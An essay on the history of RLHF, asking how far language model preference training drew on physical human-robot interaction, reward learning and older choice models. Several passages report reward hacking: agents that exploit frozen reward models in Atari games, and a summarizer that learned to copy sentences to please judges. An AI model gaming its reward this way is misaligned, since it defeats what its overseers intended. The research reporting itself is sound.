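# What language model alignment took from physical human-robot interaction

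## The two fields, and what counts as a finding carrying over

Physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) is the study of robots in physical contact with people. These robots include exoskeletons that move with the wearer, arms that guide a patient's limb through rehabilitation exercises, and factory robots that carry one end of a heavy part while a worker carries the other. Language model alignment is the work of getting AI systems that produce text to behave as people intend. Both fields face the problem that a person knows what the machine should do but cannot write it down as a complete rule. From about 2010, some robotics researchers began to treat a person's pushes, choices and corrections as evidence of what that person wants. Since about 2019, developers have trained language models on people's comparisons between texts, using mathematics closely related to that of the robotics work.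 This similarity does not establish how much of the later work came from the earlier.

### Robots that are safe to touch

Traditional industrial robots work inside cages, and pHRI began with the engineering needed to remove them. In *An atlas of physical human-robot interaction*, De Santis, Siciliano and colleagues (2008) judged a robot's mechanics, motors and control by safety and dependability. They acknowledged that there were also "cognitive" issues but set them aside.

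Engineers can measure safety in this sense. Researchers at the University of Mainz recorded the force at which slow pressure starts to hurt at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults, and the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 draws on their figures for its contact limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how a pain threshold becomes a speed limit. The specification treats human tissue as a spring of stiffness k, so it can absorb at most F²/2k of energy without pain, where F is the threshold force. A robot of effective mass M that strikes a body part of effective mass m at speed v puts at most ½μv² into the tissue, where μ = Mm/(M + m). Setting the two equal gives a top speed of v = F/√(μk), so a heavier arm has to move more slowly, and so does an arm that might hit a stiffer part of the body. The calculation does not depend on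 what the person wants the robot to do. The 2025 revision of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2, keeps the specification's limits unchanged.

The most common way of making an arm yield to a person is impedance control, which Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, set out as a general theory of manipulation. Commanding a position is enough for spray-painting or welding, where contact forces are negligible, but not for drilling or grinding. Hogan's controller therefore specifies a planned motion and, in addition, a "disturbance response": a rule for how the arm reacts when something moves it off the plan. In a simple version the rule imitates a spring and a damper:

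force = K × (planned position − actual position) + D × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness and D is the damping. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a person who holds the arm 10 centimetres off its planned path feels a pull of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. When the person lets go, the spring term pulls the arm back to that path.

Later researchers criticized the return to the plan. Kalinowska, Pilarski and Murphey (2022), in *Embodied Communication*, describe impedance control and the older, related method of admittance control (which measures force and converts it into motion) as a conservative approach. The person and robot can negotiate a movement from moment to moment, but the robot doesn't reason about the task, so someone who dislikes the path has to push again each time.

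### From disturbance to evidence

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argued that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the job wrong, so the push is information about how to do the rest of the job. This idea was part of a wider change during the 2010s. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), researchers who wanted to infer people's goals started with demonstrations, moved on to comparisons, and then found evidence in actions that weren't meant as teaching, such as switching a robot off in a panic. Even a row of shoes by the front door gives a household robot evidence of what people want, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. Kalinowska and colleagues attribute the timing to sensors and computers having become good enough that algorithms were the next thing to work on.

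Much of this research is not pHRI in the strict sense, so the definition affects who gets the credit. Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024), in *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction*, place pHRI inside human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people interact with robots of every kind. They count an interaction as physical if it happens by direct touch, through a shared object, or in close proximity. They treat social HRI, which works through speech and gesture, and teleoperation, where a person steers a robot from a distance, as separate classes. Kalinowska and colleagues, however, count using a joystick that pushes back on the hand as pHRI.

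Shared autonomy and legibility, two ideas that often turn up in comparisons with language models, come largely from the wider field of HRI. Shared autonomy divides control between a person and a machine that infers the person's goal and helps reach it. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the related term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to space robotics in the early 1990s, where the operator could be far from the robot. They also sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 by how the person gave input. The most common method was joysticks, keyboards and similar devices (54 papers), followed by devices that apply force to the user's hand or body (44), while in 30 papers the person moved the robot itself. Legibility, which is how quickly an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion, requires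 only that somebody is watching. If either idea has reached language models, the credit belongs to HRI as a whole rather than to pHRI specifically.

### Reward, trajectory and reward learning

Losey and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table. A trajectory consists of the joints' positions and speeds, and the motor commands, at every moment of the task. A reward function assigns higher numbers to trajectories the person prefers. Theirs is a weighted sum of features, each scored from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for the effort the person spends pushing the arm.

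Suppose only two features matter, how upright the mug stays and how close to the table it travels. One trajectory keeps the mug perfectly upright but carries it high, and scores 1.0 for uprightness and 0.2 for closeness. Another stays low but tilts the mug a little, and scores 0.7 and 0.9. A person who gives uprightness a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1 values the first trajectory at 3.2 and the second at 3.0, and so prefers the first. A person who gives both features a weight of 1 values them at 1.2 and 1.6, and prefers the second.

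Reward learning does this calculation in reverse. The robot starts without knowing the weights and sees that a person shown both trajectories picked the upright one. That choice fits only if the weight on uprightness is more than 7/3 of the weight on closeness, so the robot can rule out every other combination. Jeon and colleagues describe each comparison as a cut through the space of possible reward functions, and later comparisons narrow what is left. Because people make mistakes, many methods replace the clean cut with the assumption that the probability of choosing an option rises with its reward.

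A reward function written by hand can contain loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which machines exploited them, including game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards. Demonstrations require a person who can do the task well, which is harder than judging between two attempts. People also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

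### How comparisons train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first and largest round of training teaches it to predict the next token in text from the web, which does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia.

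Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic remedy. OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lambert lays out the steps:

1. Developers start with supervised training. They show the model roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, and it learns the format of answering.
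2. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which of two they prefer. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for this step.
3. From these pairs developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It usually starts as a copy of the model from the first step, and it outputs a single number for any answer.
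4. Finally the language model answers new prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The last step needs a brake. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that pursues its scores too hard drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore maximize

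average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of the model that entered this step. A large β holds the model close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents DPO, a method in which developers train the language model directly on preference pairs, with a simple loss and no separate reward model. Lambert says it solves the same optimization problem as RLHF with fewer components.

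In terms of the mug example, the text is the trajectory and the reward model is the learned reward function. The match is incomplete, as Lambert explains. A robot's action changes the situation in which it acts next, whereas in standard RLHF the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the answer ends the episode, and the whole answer receives one score. A person cannot intervene partway through the answer, as they could by taking hold of a robot's arm.

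RLHF has also become a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. According to Lambert, developers in 2026 combine it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and some then merge several specialist models into one (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3). Lambert says preference training is mainly used for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A lesson from robotics about human feedback would apply most directly to preference training.

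### Three tests

Claims that robotics shaped language model alignment run together several kinds of evidence, which are better kept apart.

A finding counts as borrowed if later researchers cite the earlier work as a source for their method, or if the same people did both pieces of work. A researcher's move from one field to the other is only weak evidence of borrowing. Lambert, for instance, took a doctorate in robotics and then built an RLHF team shortly after the release of ChatGPT. This shows that the two communities are in contact, but not that any particular method carried over.

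An idea passes the formal test if both fields use the same mathematical object, so that relabelling the symbols turns an equation about trajectories into one about texts. An idea can pass this test without any contact between the fields if both took the object from a common source.

A finding passes the result test when an experiment with language models reproduces what researchers found with robots, either that a technique helps or that people behave in a certain way. This is the hardest test to pass and the most useful to anyone building a system, because it is the only one that gives evidence about whether the technique works.

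The idea that a push on a robot's arm reveals the person's reward function does well on the formal test of carrying over but badly on the historical one. Jeon and colleagues show that pushes and comparisons can both be treated as choices from a set of options, where each option corresponds to a trajectory and people are more likely to choose better trajectories. Learning from pushes therefore has the same formal structure as the comparison step of RLHF. But InstructGPT's developers credit their method to Christiano and colleagues (2017), who had people compare clips of agents playing Atari games, and to Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who worked on summaries. Losey and colleagues also published the first part of their work on pushes in 2017, which makes it an unlikely source for Christiano's group, and the formula that covers both kinds of feedback dates from 2020. Losey and colleagues found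 that participants preferred a robot arm that learned from their pushes, but it would take an experiment with drafts, not just a shared formula, to show whether people who edit a chatbot's drafts benefit in the same way.

There are three main views of how the fields are connected. The first is that preference training descends from robot reward learning, through researchers who had people compare short clips of behaviour and then brought the method to language models. The second is that the two fields separately took their mathematics from much older work on how people choose and rank. The third is that developers of language models kept the comparisons but dropped the live exchange, in which a person steps in during the task and the machine changes course at once.

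## The view that preference training descends from robot reward learning

The case for descent rests on three papers. In 2017 researchers trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. In 2018 some of the same people combined those choices with demonstrations, and in 2019 some of them applied the method to a language model. Each paper cites the earlier ones, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, is an author of all three. This is good evidence that the later work drew on the 2017 paper, but it doesn't show how much that paper took from robotics, or whether any of that came from work on physical contact.

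### Choosing between clips of simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train machines on tasks where people can recognize success but cannot specify or demonstrate it. One of their examples is a robot that scrambles an egg. A designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. Demonstrations don't help much either if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's.

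The system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent, the program that controls the simulated robot, acts and adjusts itself to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system sends a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, a neural network called the reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far, and the agent trains on the reward model's updated predictions.

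To get from choices to rewards, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which they credit to a 1952 paper in statistics. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over every step of each clip. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often the stronger one wins.

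Training then minimizes a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the clip the person chose)

The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the clip that the model rated at 73%, and 1.31 if they choose the other, in which case training changes the network more. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make careless mistakes when one clip is obviously better. This limits the predicted probability to at most 95%.

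The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a true reward that they knew but the agent could not see. With 700 comparisons from a person, the agent performed nearly as well on the robotics tasks as one trained directly on the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds each, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The evidence from people is limited in one respect, because each task had only a single run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied those answers for two of the eight tasks.

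The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most games, but in Q*bert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the game's own score. Random exploration rarely gets the agent past another car, and people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Human feedback also helped with the simulated "ant" robot, where the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved a useful hint.

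The researchers also taught behaviours that nobody had a reward function for. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They estimated that the Atari games required about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, so human judgement no longer cost much more than the computing.

The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalize large motor torques. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because someone watching a video cannot see torque. This sets their work apart from pHRI, where a person with a hand on a real arm would feel it.

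### Feedback during training

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, and this is the finding with the most bearing on later practice. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only about the behaviour the agent showed early on. The agent then moved on to behaviour the model had never covered and exploited its mistakes. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endlessly repeating volleys. The researchers ran these tests with simulated answers computed from the true reward, so the result does not depend on how people judge.

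Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor" of their *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which tested the point more severely. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, an annotator could mark an exploit as bad soon after it appeared, and the researchers saw no persistent exploitation.

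### The debts that the 2017 paper acknowledges

Christiano and colleagues (2017) say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their method of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012). Akrour's group worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and assumed that reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. They asked people to compare whole trajectories, while Christiano's group used short clips. Wilson's group also asked about short stretches of behaviour, but they assumed that reward measured the distance to an unknown ideal way of acting, and their experiments used simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scale. They replaced the hand-written features with neural networks and showed that the idea still worked.

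This line of work came more from machine learning than from robotics. The papers by Akrour and Wilson appeared at machine learning conferences. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, a decade before the name RLHF appeared.

Christiano and colleagues do cite robotics research. Their method for choosing which clips to show people resembles one that Daniel and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2014. The cited work closest to pHRI is a 2011 paper by Pilarski and colleagues, who had people train the controller of a prosthesis that responds to signals from the wearer's muscles. Christiano and colleagues cite it mainly as a contrast, because that system learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would take far too much human time for an agent that needs thousands of hours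 of practice.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early form of the assistance game. In this framework a person and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximize the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues write that their work "could also be seen" as a special case in which the person can only state preferences. This is another link between their 2017 paper and robotics, because a leading robotics researcher helped to write the framework. But the wording suggests that Christiano and colleagues noticed the fit and did not derive their method from the framework, whereas they say explicitly that they follow Akrour and Wilson.

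There is therefore good evidence that preference training descends from reward learning. Robots were among the main test cases for reward learning, but they were only simulated. The citations give little support to the idea that preference training descends from research on people touching robots.

### One formula for comparisons, pushes and the off switch

The best mathematical argument for this view is the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, which treats every piece of feedback as a choice. It needs two ingredients. The first is the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done. The second is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for. This is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a push or a button press is not a trajectory. The probability that the person picks option c then follows the Boltzmann choice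 model:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum over every option c′ in C of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function and β measures how rational the person is. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Rewards of 2 and 1 again give 73%, whether the options are two clips of a robot or two paragraphs from a chatbot, because the formula uses only the rewards and β. With the same rewards, the person chooses at random if β is 0, and chooses the higher-reward option 95% of the time if β is 3.

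The three kinds of feedback differ only in the two ingredients:

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips shown | The clip itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have made at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Stay still from now on, or carry out the plan |

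A push takes the most work to interpret, because the person moves the arm at one moment but the reward depends on the whole path. Jeon and colleagues therefore look for the trajectory that stays closest to the original plan, keeps the same start and end, and passes through the position the person pushed the arm to. Their measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so if someone pushes the arm down 10 centimetres halfway through, the path on either side also drops, by less and less towards the two ends. The robot then infers which reward functions would make this bent path better than the paths that other pushes would have produced.

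For the off switch, suppose the robot's plan would knock over a glass. Carrying it out has a reward of −2, and stopping has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the person presses the button 95% of the time. A robot that isn't given the rewards infers from the press that its plan was probably bad, and it can use that inference the next time it makes a similar plan.

This backward reasoning uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Function A gives the two options rewards of 2 and 1, and function B gives them 1 and 2. When the person picks the first option, the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%. If the person then pushes the arm, and A and B give that push probabilities of 73% and 27%, the probability of A rises to 88%. The push and the comparison count equally because the same formula applies to both. Preference training for language models normally uses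 a simpler version, in which developers fit a single reward model that makes the observed choices as likely as possible and do not track every reward function that might explain them.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that with any feedback other than explicit comparisons, the designer has to guess what the person's options were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function. When a person pushes a robot, for example, the robot never observes the pushes the person decided against. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, so the designer doesn't have to guess. The formula has other weaknesses as a description of people, and these also apply to comparisons.

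The formalism also allows a robot to identify the most informative kind of feedback. In the environments they tested, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Ibarz and colleagues had already used this order in Atari games, where starting from demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. InstructGPT's training followed the same order, but this is only weak evidence of descent from robot reward learning, because a language model needs examples anyway to learn the format of answering.

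The formalism came too late to have shaped either the 2017 experiments or the first application to text. Jeon and colleagues describe a sequence in which robotics researchers introduced the Boltzmann model with actively chosen comparisons in 2016, others generated new comparisons from scratch in 2017, and Christiano's group brought in neural networks. They put the works in this order afterwards, which does not show that one led to the next. Christiano and colleagues cite neither of the two robotics papers. Jeon and colleagues also thank Paul Christiano for comments on their manuscript, so the two groups were reading each other's work by 2020 at the latest.

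### From clips to paragraphs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles or Reddit posts.

Ziegler and colleagues kept much of the 2017 method, and they say they follow it in asking people to pick the best output. Like Christiano's group, they found that people gave inconsistent answers when asked for a score. They showed four outputs at a time instead of two, because reading the prompt takes time and a person who has read it can judge more answers to it. The loss uses the Boltzmann formula with four options. If the best answer has a reward of 2 and the other three have 1, the formula predicts that people will pick the best one 48% of the time,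 compared with 25% if they guessed.

The structure of the task changed more, from a long interaction with a reward at every step to one prompt, one answer and one score. This made the comparisons easier to interpret in one way, because all four texts answered the same prompt. The clips of robots generally started from different situations, so a person might prefer a clip partly because the robot had started in a better position.

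Ziegler and colleagues also added the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. When they trained without it, the model produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "easily easily easily!" They took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it on music and dialogue, so this part of standard RLHF did not come from robotics.

In the style tasks, after 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The summaries showed how reward learning can go wrong with text. After 60,000 human judgements, people preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was mostly copying sentences from the source, and it did worse than a trivial method that copies the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues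 suspect that the judges used copying as a quick check for accuracy and that the model learned to satisfy it.

The 2017 finding about timing held for summaries but not for the style tasks, where it made no difference whether people judged the original model's text before training or the current model's text during it. For summaries, people preferred the model trained with feedback collected during training for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (elsewhere in the paper, the figure for Reddit is 71%). Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed too little data for timing to matter. They also warn that results varied a good deal between training runs, and that they could not afford to repeat many runs with human feedback.

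Live collection was also hard to manage. A bug in any one part stopped everything, and by the time the labelling company noticed a careless worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that worker's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, where developers collect judgements, train on them with the reward model frozen, and then collect more. This keeps some of the benefit of fresh feedback, but people no longer respond to the model while it is changing.

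In one accident, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the model producing fluent text. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line. In the terms that Jeon and colleagues used a year later, the labellers could give feedback through comparisons but not through an off switch.

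### What careers and co-authorship can prove

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 and 2019 papers. This overlap and the explicit citations settle that preference training for language models came from the work on clips. The overlap alone would not be enough, since people often abandon their old methods when they change subject. None of the 2017 paper's six authors listed a robotics laboratory as an affiliation.

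Anca Dragan is the clearest case of a researcher moving from robotics into language model alignment. She did her doctorate on legible motion planning at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, according to a profile entitled *Anca Dragan*, and then set up a laboratory at Berkeley. An early biography, L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, gives her goal as enabling robots to work with, around and in support of people. A later one, Underline's *Anca Dragan*, gives nearly the same goal for AI agents, including language models. In it, she says that alignment has been a core problem for the laboratory since it began, and that the laboratory's approach is to learn reward functions from many forms of feedback while keeping track of uncertainty. In February 2024, WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that she was leading the new organization. Her work there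 included helping Gemini models understand human preferences better.

This is first-hand evidence that one researcher sees the two subjects as continuous. It cannot show that she brought preference training to language models, because InstructGPT was already two years old when she took the post. She could have brought other ideas, such as tracking uncertainty about the reward, but the move alone does not show that she did.

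Other researchers' work also connects the two fields, though less neatly. In 2009, Brad Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, in which a person trains an agent by rewarding it directly. Christiano and colleagues cite it as earlier work on learning from real human feedback, though in much simpler settings. Knox later led a paper on learning from preferences that appears among Dragan's presentations. Kaufmann and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Hejna and Sadigh as an application of RLHF to robotics. Ziegler's group had applied the method to text three years earlier, so some of the influence also ran from language models back to robotics.

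Rohin Shah's career shows why a shared background is weak evidence of a shared method. In 2019 he and Dragan helped write the paper behind the example of the shoes by the front door. He now works on alignment at Google DeepMind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes his team's work there over the previous two years and does not mention robots. The work includes monitoring the reasoning that models write down, studying their internal workings, and having models debate each other so that people can judge them better.

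## The view that both fields drew on older work about choice and ranking

On the rival account, robot reward learning and preference training resemble each other because both drew on the same older work. Statisticians and psychologists worked out the formula for modeling choices, control engineers developed the optimization methods, and economists had long used a single number to represent what a person wants. Before 2017, language-processing researchers were also training systems on ratings of conversations and translations. If these sources are enough to explain preference training, research on simulated robots was only one of several efforts that combined the same ideas.

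### The choice formula

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry did not know of that paper when they arrived at the same formula in 1952. Christiano and colleagues also point to older work, describing their formula as a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, named after two psychologists of the late 1950s. Roger Shepard was studying how learners generalize from one stimulus to another, and Duncan Luce was looking for general laws of choice.

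The formula appears so often because it follows from very mild assumptions. One derivation, from 1955, assumes only that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, then they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each item can have a score, with the difference between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds. Here C scores 0, B scores 1.10 and A scores 1.79. Converting the odds back into probabilities gives the Bradley-Terry model.

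The version for more than two options follows from Luce's 1959 axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose someone picks among three drafts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the third draft is withdrawn, the other two must keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. Ziegler and colleagues used this version for choices among four texts, and Jeon and colleagues used it for pushes on a robot arm.

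Hamilton and colleagues list about two dozen ways to derive the formula, including one from sudden-death play-offs. Two researchers derived it from the principle of maximum entropy, one in 1986 and the other in 1988, and the second apparently did not know about the first. Others have applied the model to wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts. Because the formula is so common, its use in both fields is weak evidence that either took it from the other. An unusual assumption shared by both fields would be stronger evidence, such as the 2017 paper's assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

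### Economics and control theory

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, give the broadest version of this view. They begin the history of preferences with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how likely an outcome is as well as how good it is. They then trace the idea through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasures and pains to the utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem shows that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, those choices maximize the average of some number, called utility. Designers can use this result to justify replacing preferences with a reward function.

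The optimization method has a different origin, in work on control problems. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed an equation for the value of a situation, based on the reward available now and the value of the situations that can follow. Modern reinforcement learning builds on this equation. According to Lambert and colleagues, engineers developed these tools for problems with a clear best answer, such as using the least energy, while RLHF applies them to human preferences, which change over time and conflict. They see a risk in carrying over the assumptions behind the tools.

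They also observe that researchers writing about RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour and is closely related to training a reward model. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. If RLHF researchers saw robot learning as the source of their method, they ought to mention inverse reinforcement learning often, because roboticists have used it so much. But the observation is a general impression, not a citation count, and it fits the later literature better than the 2017 paper, in which Christiano and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning on the first page as the natural choice when demonstrations are available. The gap has since narrowed. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team applied the technique directly to language models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement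 Learning*, on the grounds that most language model training is already a form of imitation.

The control theory origin is compatible with a role for robotics. Lambert and colleagues note that control problems motivated most of the prominent advances in reinforcement learning before ChatGPT, and they include fast robots among their examples. An algorithm could therefore reach language models through robotics even if the theory behind it is much older.

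### Coactive learning

Learning from corrections also has a source outside robotics. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, started by observing that people often improve a result without making it perfect. A search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks B and D, which suggests that the order B, D, A, C would have been better. A film service recommends one film and the customer rents another. Someone fixes a few errors in a machine translation. In each case the system learns which of two results is better, but not how good either is or what the best result would be.

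The learner assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of known features. In each round it shows the result that scores highest under its current weights, the user returns something a little better, and the learner updates:

new weights = old weights + features of the user's version − features of the system's version

Suppose a film service rates films from 0 to 1 on humour and action, and starts with both weights at zero. It recommends a film rated 0.2 for humour and 0.9 for action, but the customer rents one rated 0.8 and 0.5. The service subtracts the recommended film's ratings from the rented film's and adds the differences to the weights, which become 0.6 for humour and −0.4 for action. The rented film now scores 0.28 and the recommended one −0.24, so the service would rank the rented film higher, as the customer did.

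Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by average regret, the average gap in utility between the best possible result and the one the system showed. If every correction closes at least a fraction α of that gap, then after T rounds

average regret ≤ 2 × R × ‖w‖ / (α × √T)

where R is the greatest length a list of features can have and ‖w‖ is the length of the user's true list of weights. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the bound to a tenth. Timid corrections cost time: if users close 10% of the gap instead of 50%, the system needs 25 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Corrections that fall short of α add a further term, their average shortfall divided by α, which does not shrink if users go on making mistakes at the same rate. Waiting to update until k corrections have come in multiplies the bound above by √k. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve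 on the 1/√T rate in general.

The guarantee depends on people's corrections being improvements. To check this, the researchers took records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google and moved every clicked result to the top of its list. Five assessors judged the new order better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicks remained informative when students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

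Shivaswamy and Joachims mention "personal robotics" once, as a possible application of coactive learning. Roboticists later used the method to learn from corrections to robot arms, so in this case the idea came into robotics from outside. This helps explain why learning from a push on a robot arm resembles learning from an edit. It explains less about RLHF, because Christiano and colleagues do not cite coactive learning, and the method's guarantee for weighted sums of features does not cover a neural reward model.

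### Learning from feedback on language before 2017

Translation researchers were working on learning from corrections even earlier. In their 2015 paper, *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen credit pioneering work from 2008 on systems that learn from translators' edits. That was nine years before Losey and colleagues first published on pushes. Sokolov and colleagues took coactive learning from Shivaswamy and Joachims and tested it on French-to-English translation. Regret and translation errors both fell, even when each correction closed only a tenth of the gap to the best translation. However, they simulated the corrections by picking better translations from a list, without using translators, and they note that most earlier work on learning from edits had also used simulations.

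The same group then tried a weaker signal. In a bandit problem, the learner sees the payoff only of the option it picked. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, had a system produce one translation and receive one score for it, without seeing a correct version. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* extended this to neural networks in April 2017, two months before Christiano's group released their paper. In July, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* modelled its feedback on the one-to-five-star ratings that Facebook's users could give to translations. The system gets a rating for only one of about 10⁹⁴ possible translations of a 20-word sentence, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

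Standard RLHF also gives each answer a single score, and Lambert and colleagues classify it as a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before it chooses. On the formal test, RLHF is therefore closer to this translation work than to a robot that earns reward at every step. But all three bandit papers computed their scores from reference translations instead of getting them from people, and none needed a model of human preferences.

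Translation researchers got mixed results when they collected feedback from real people. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier attempt with 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles had failed, probably because the ratings were unreliable. They therefore asked 16 students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others to compare pairs of translations. Agreement within the two groups was similar, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for how harshly each person rated raised the figure for ratings to 0.28.

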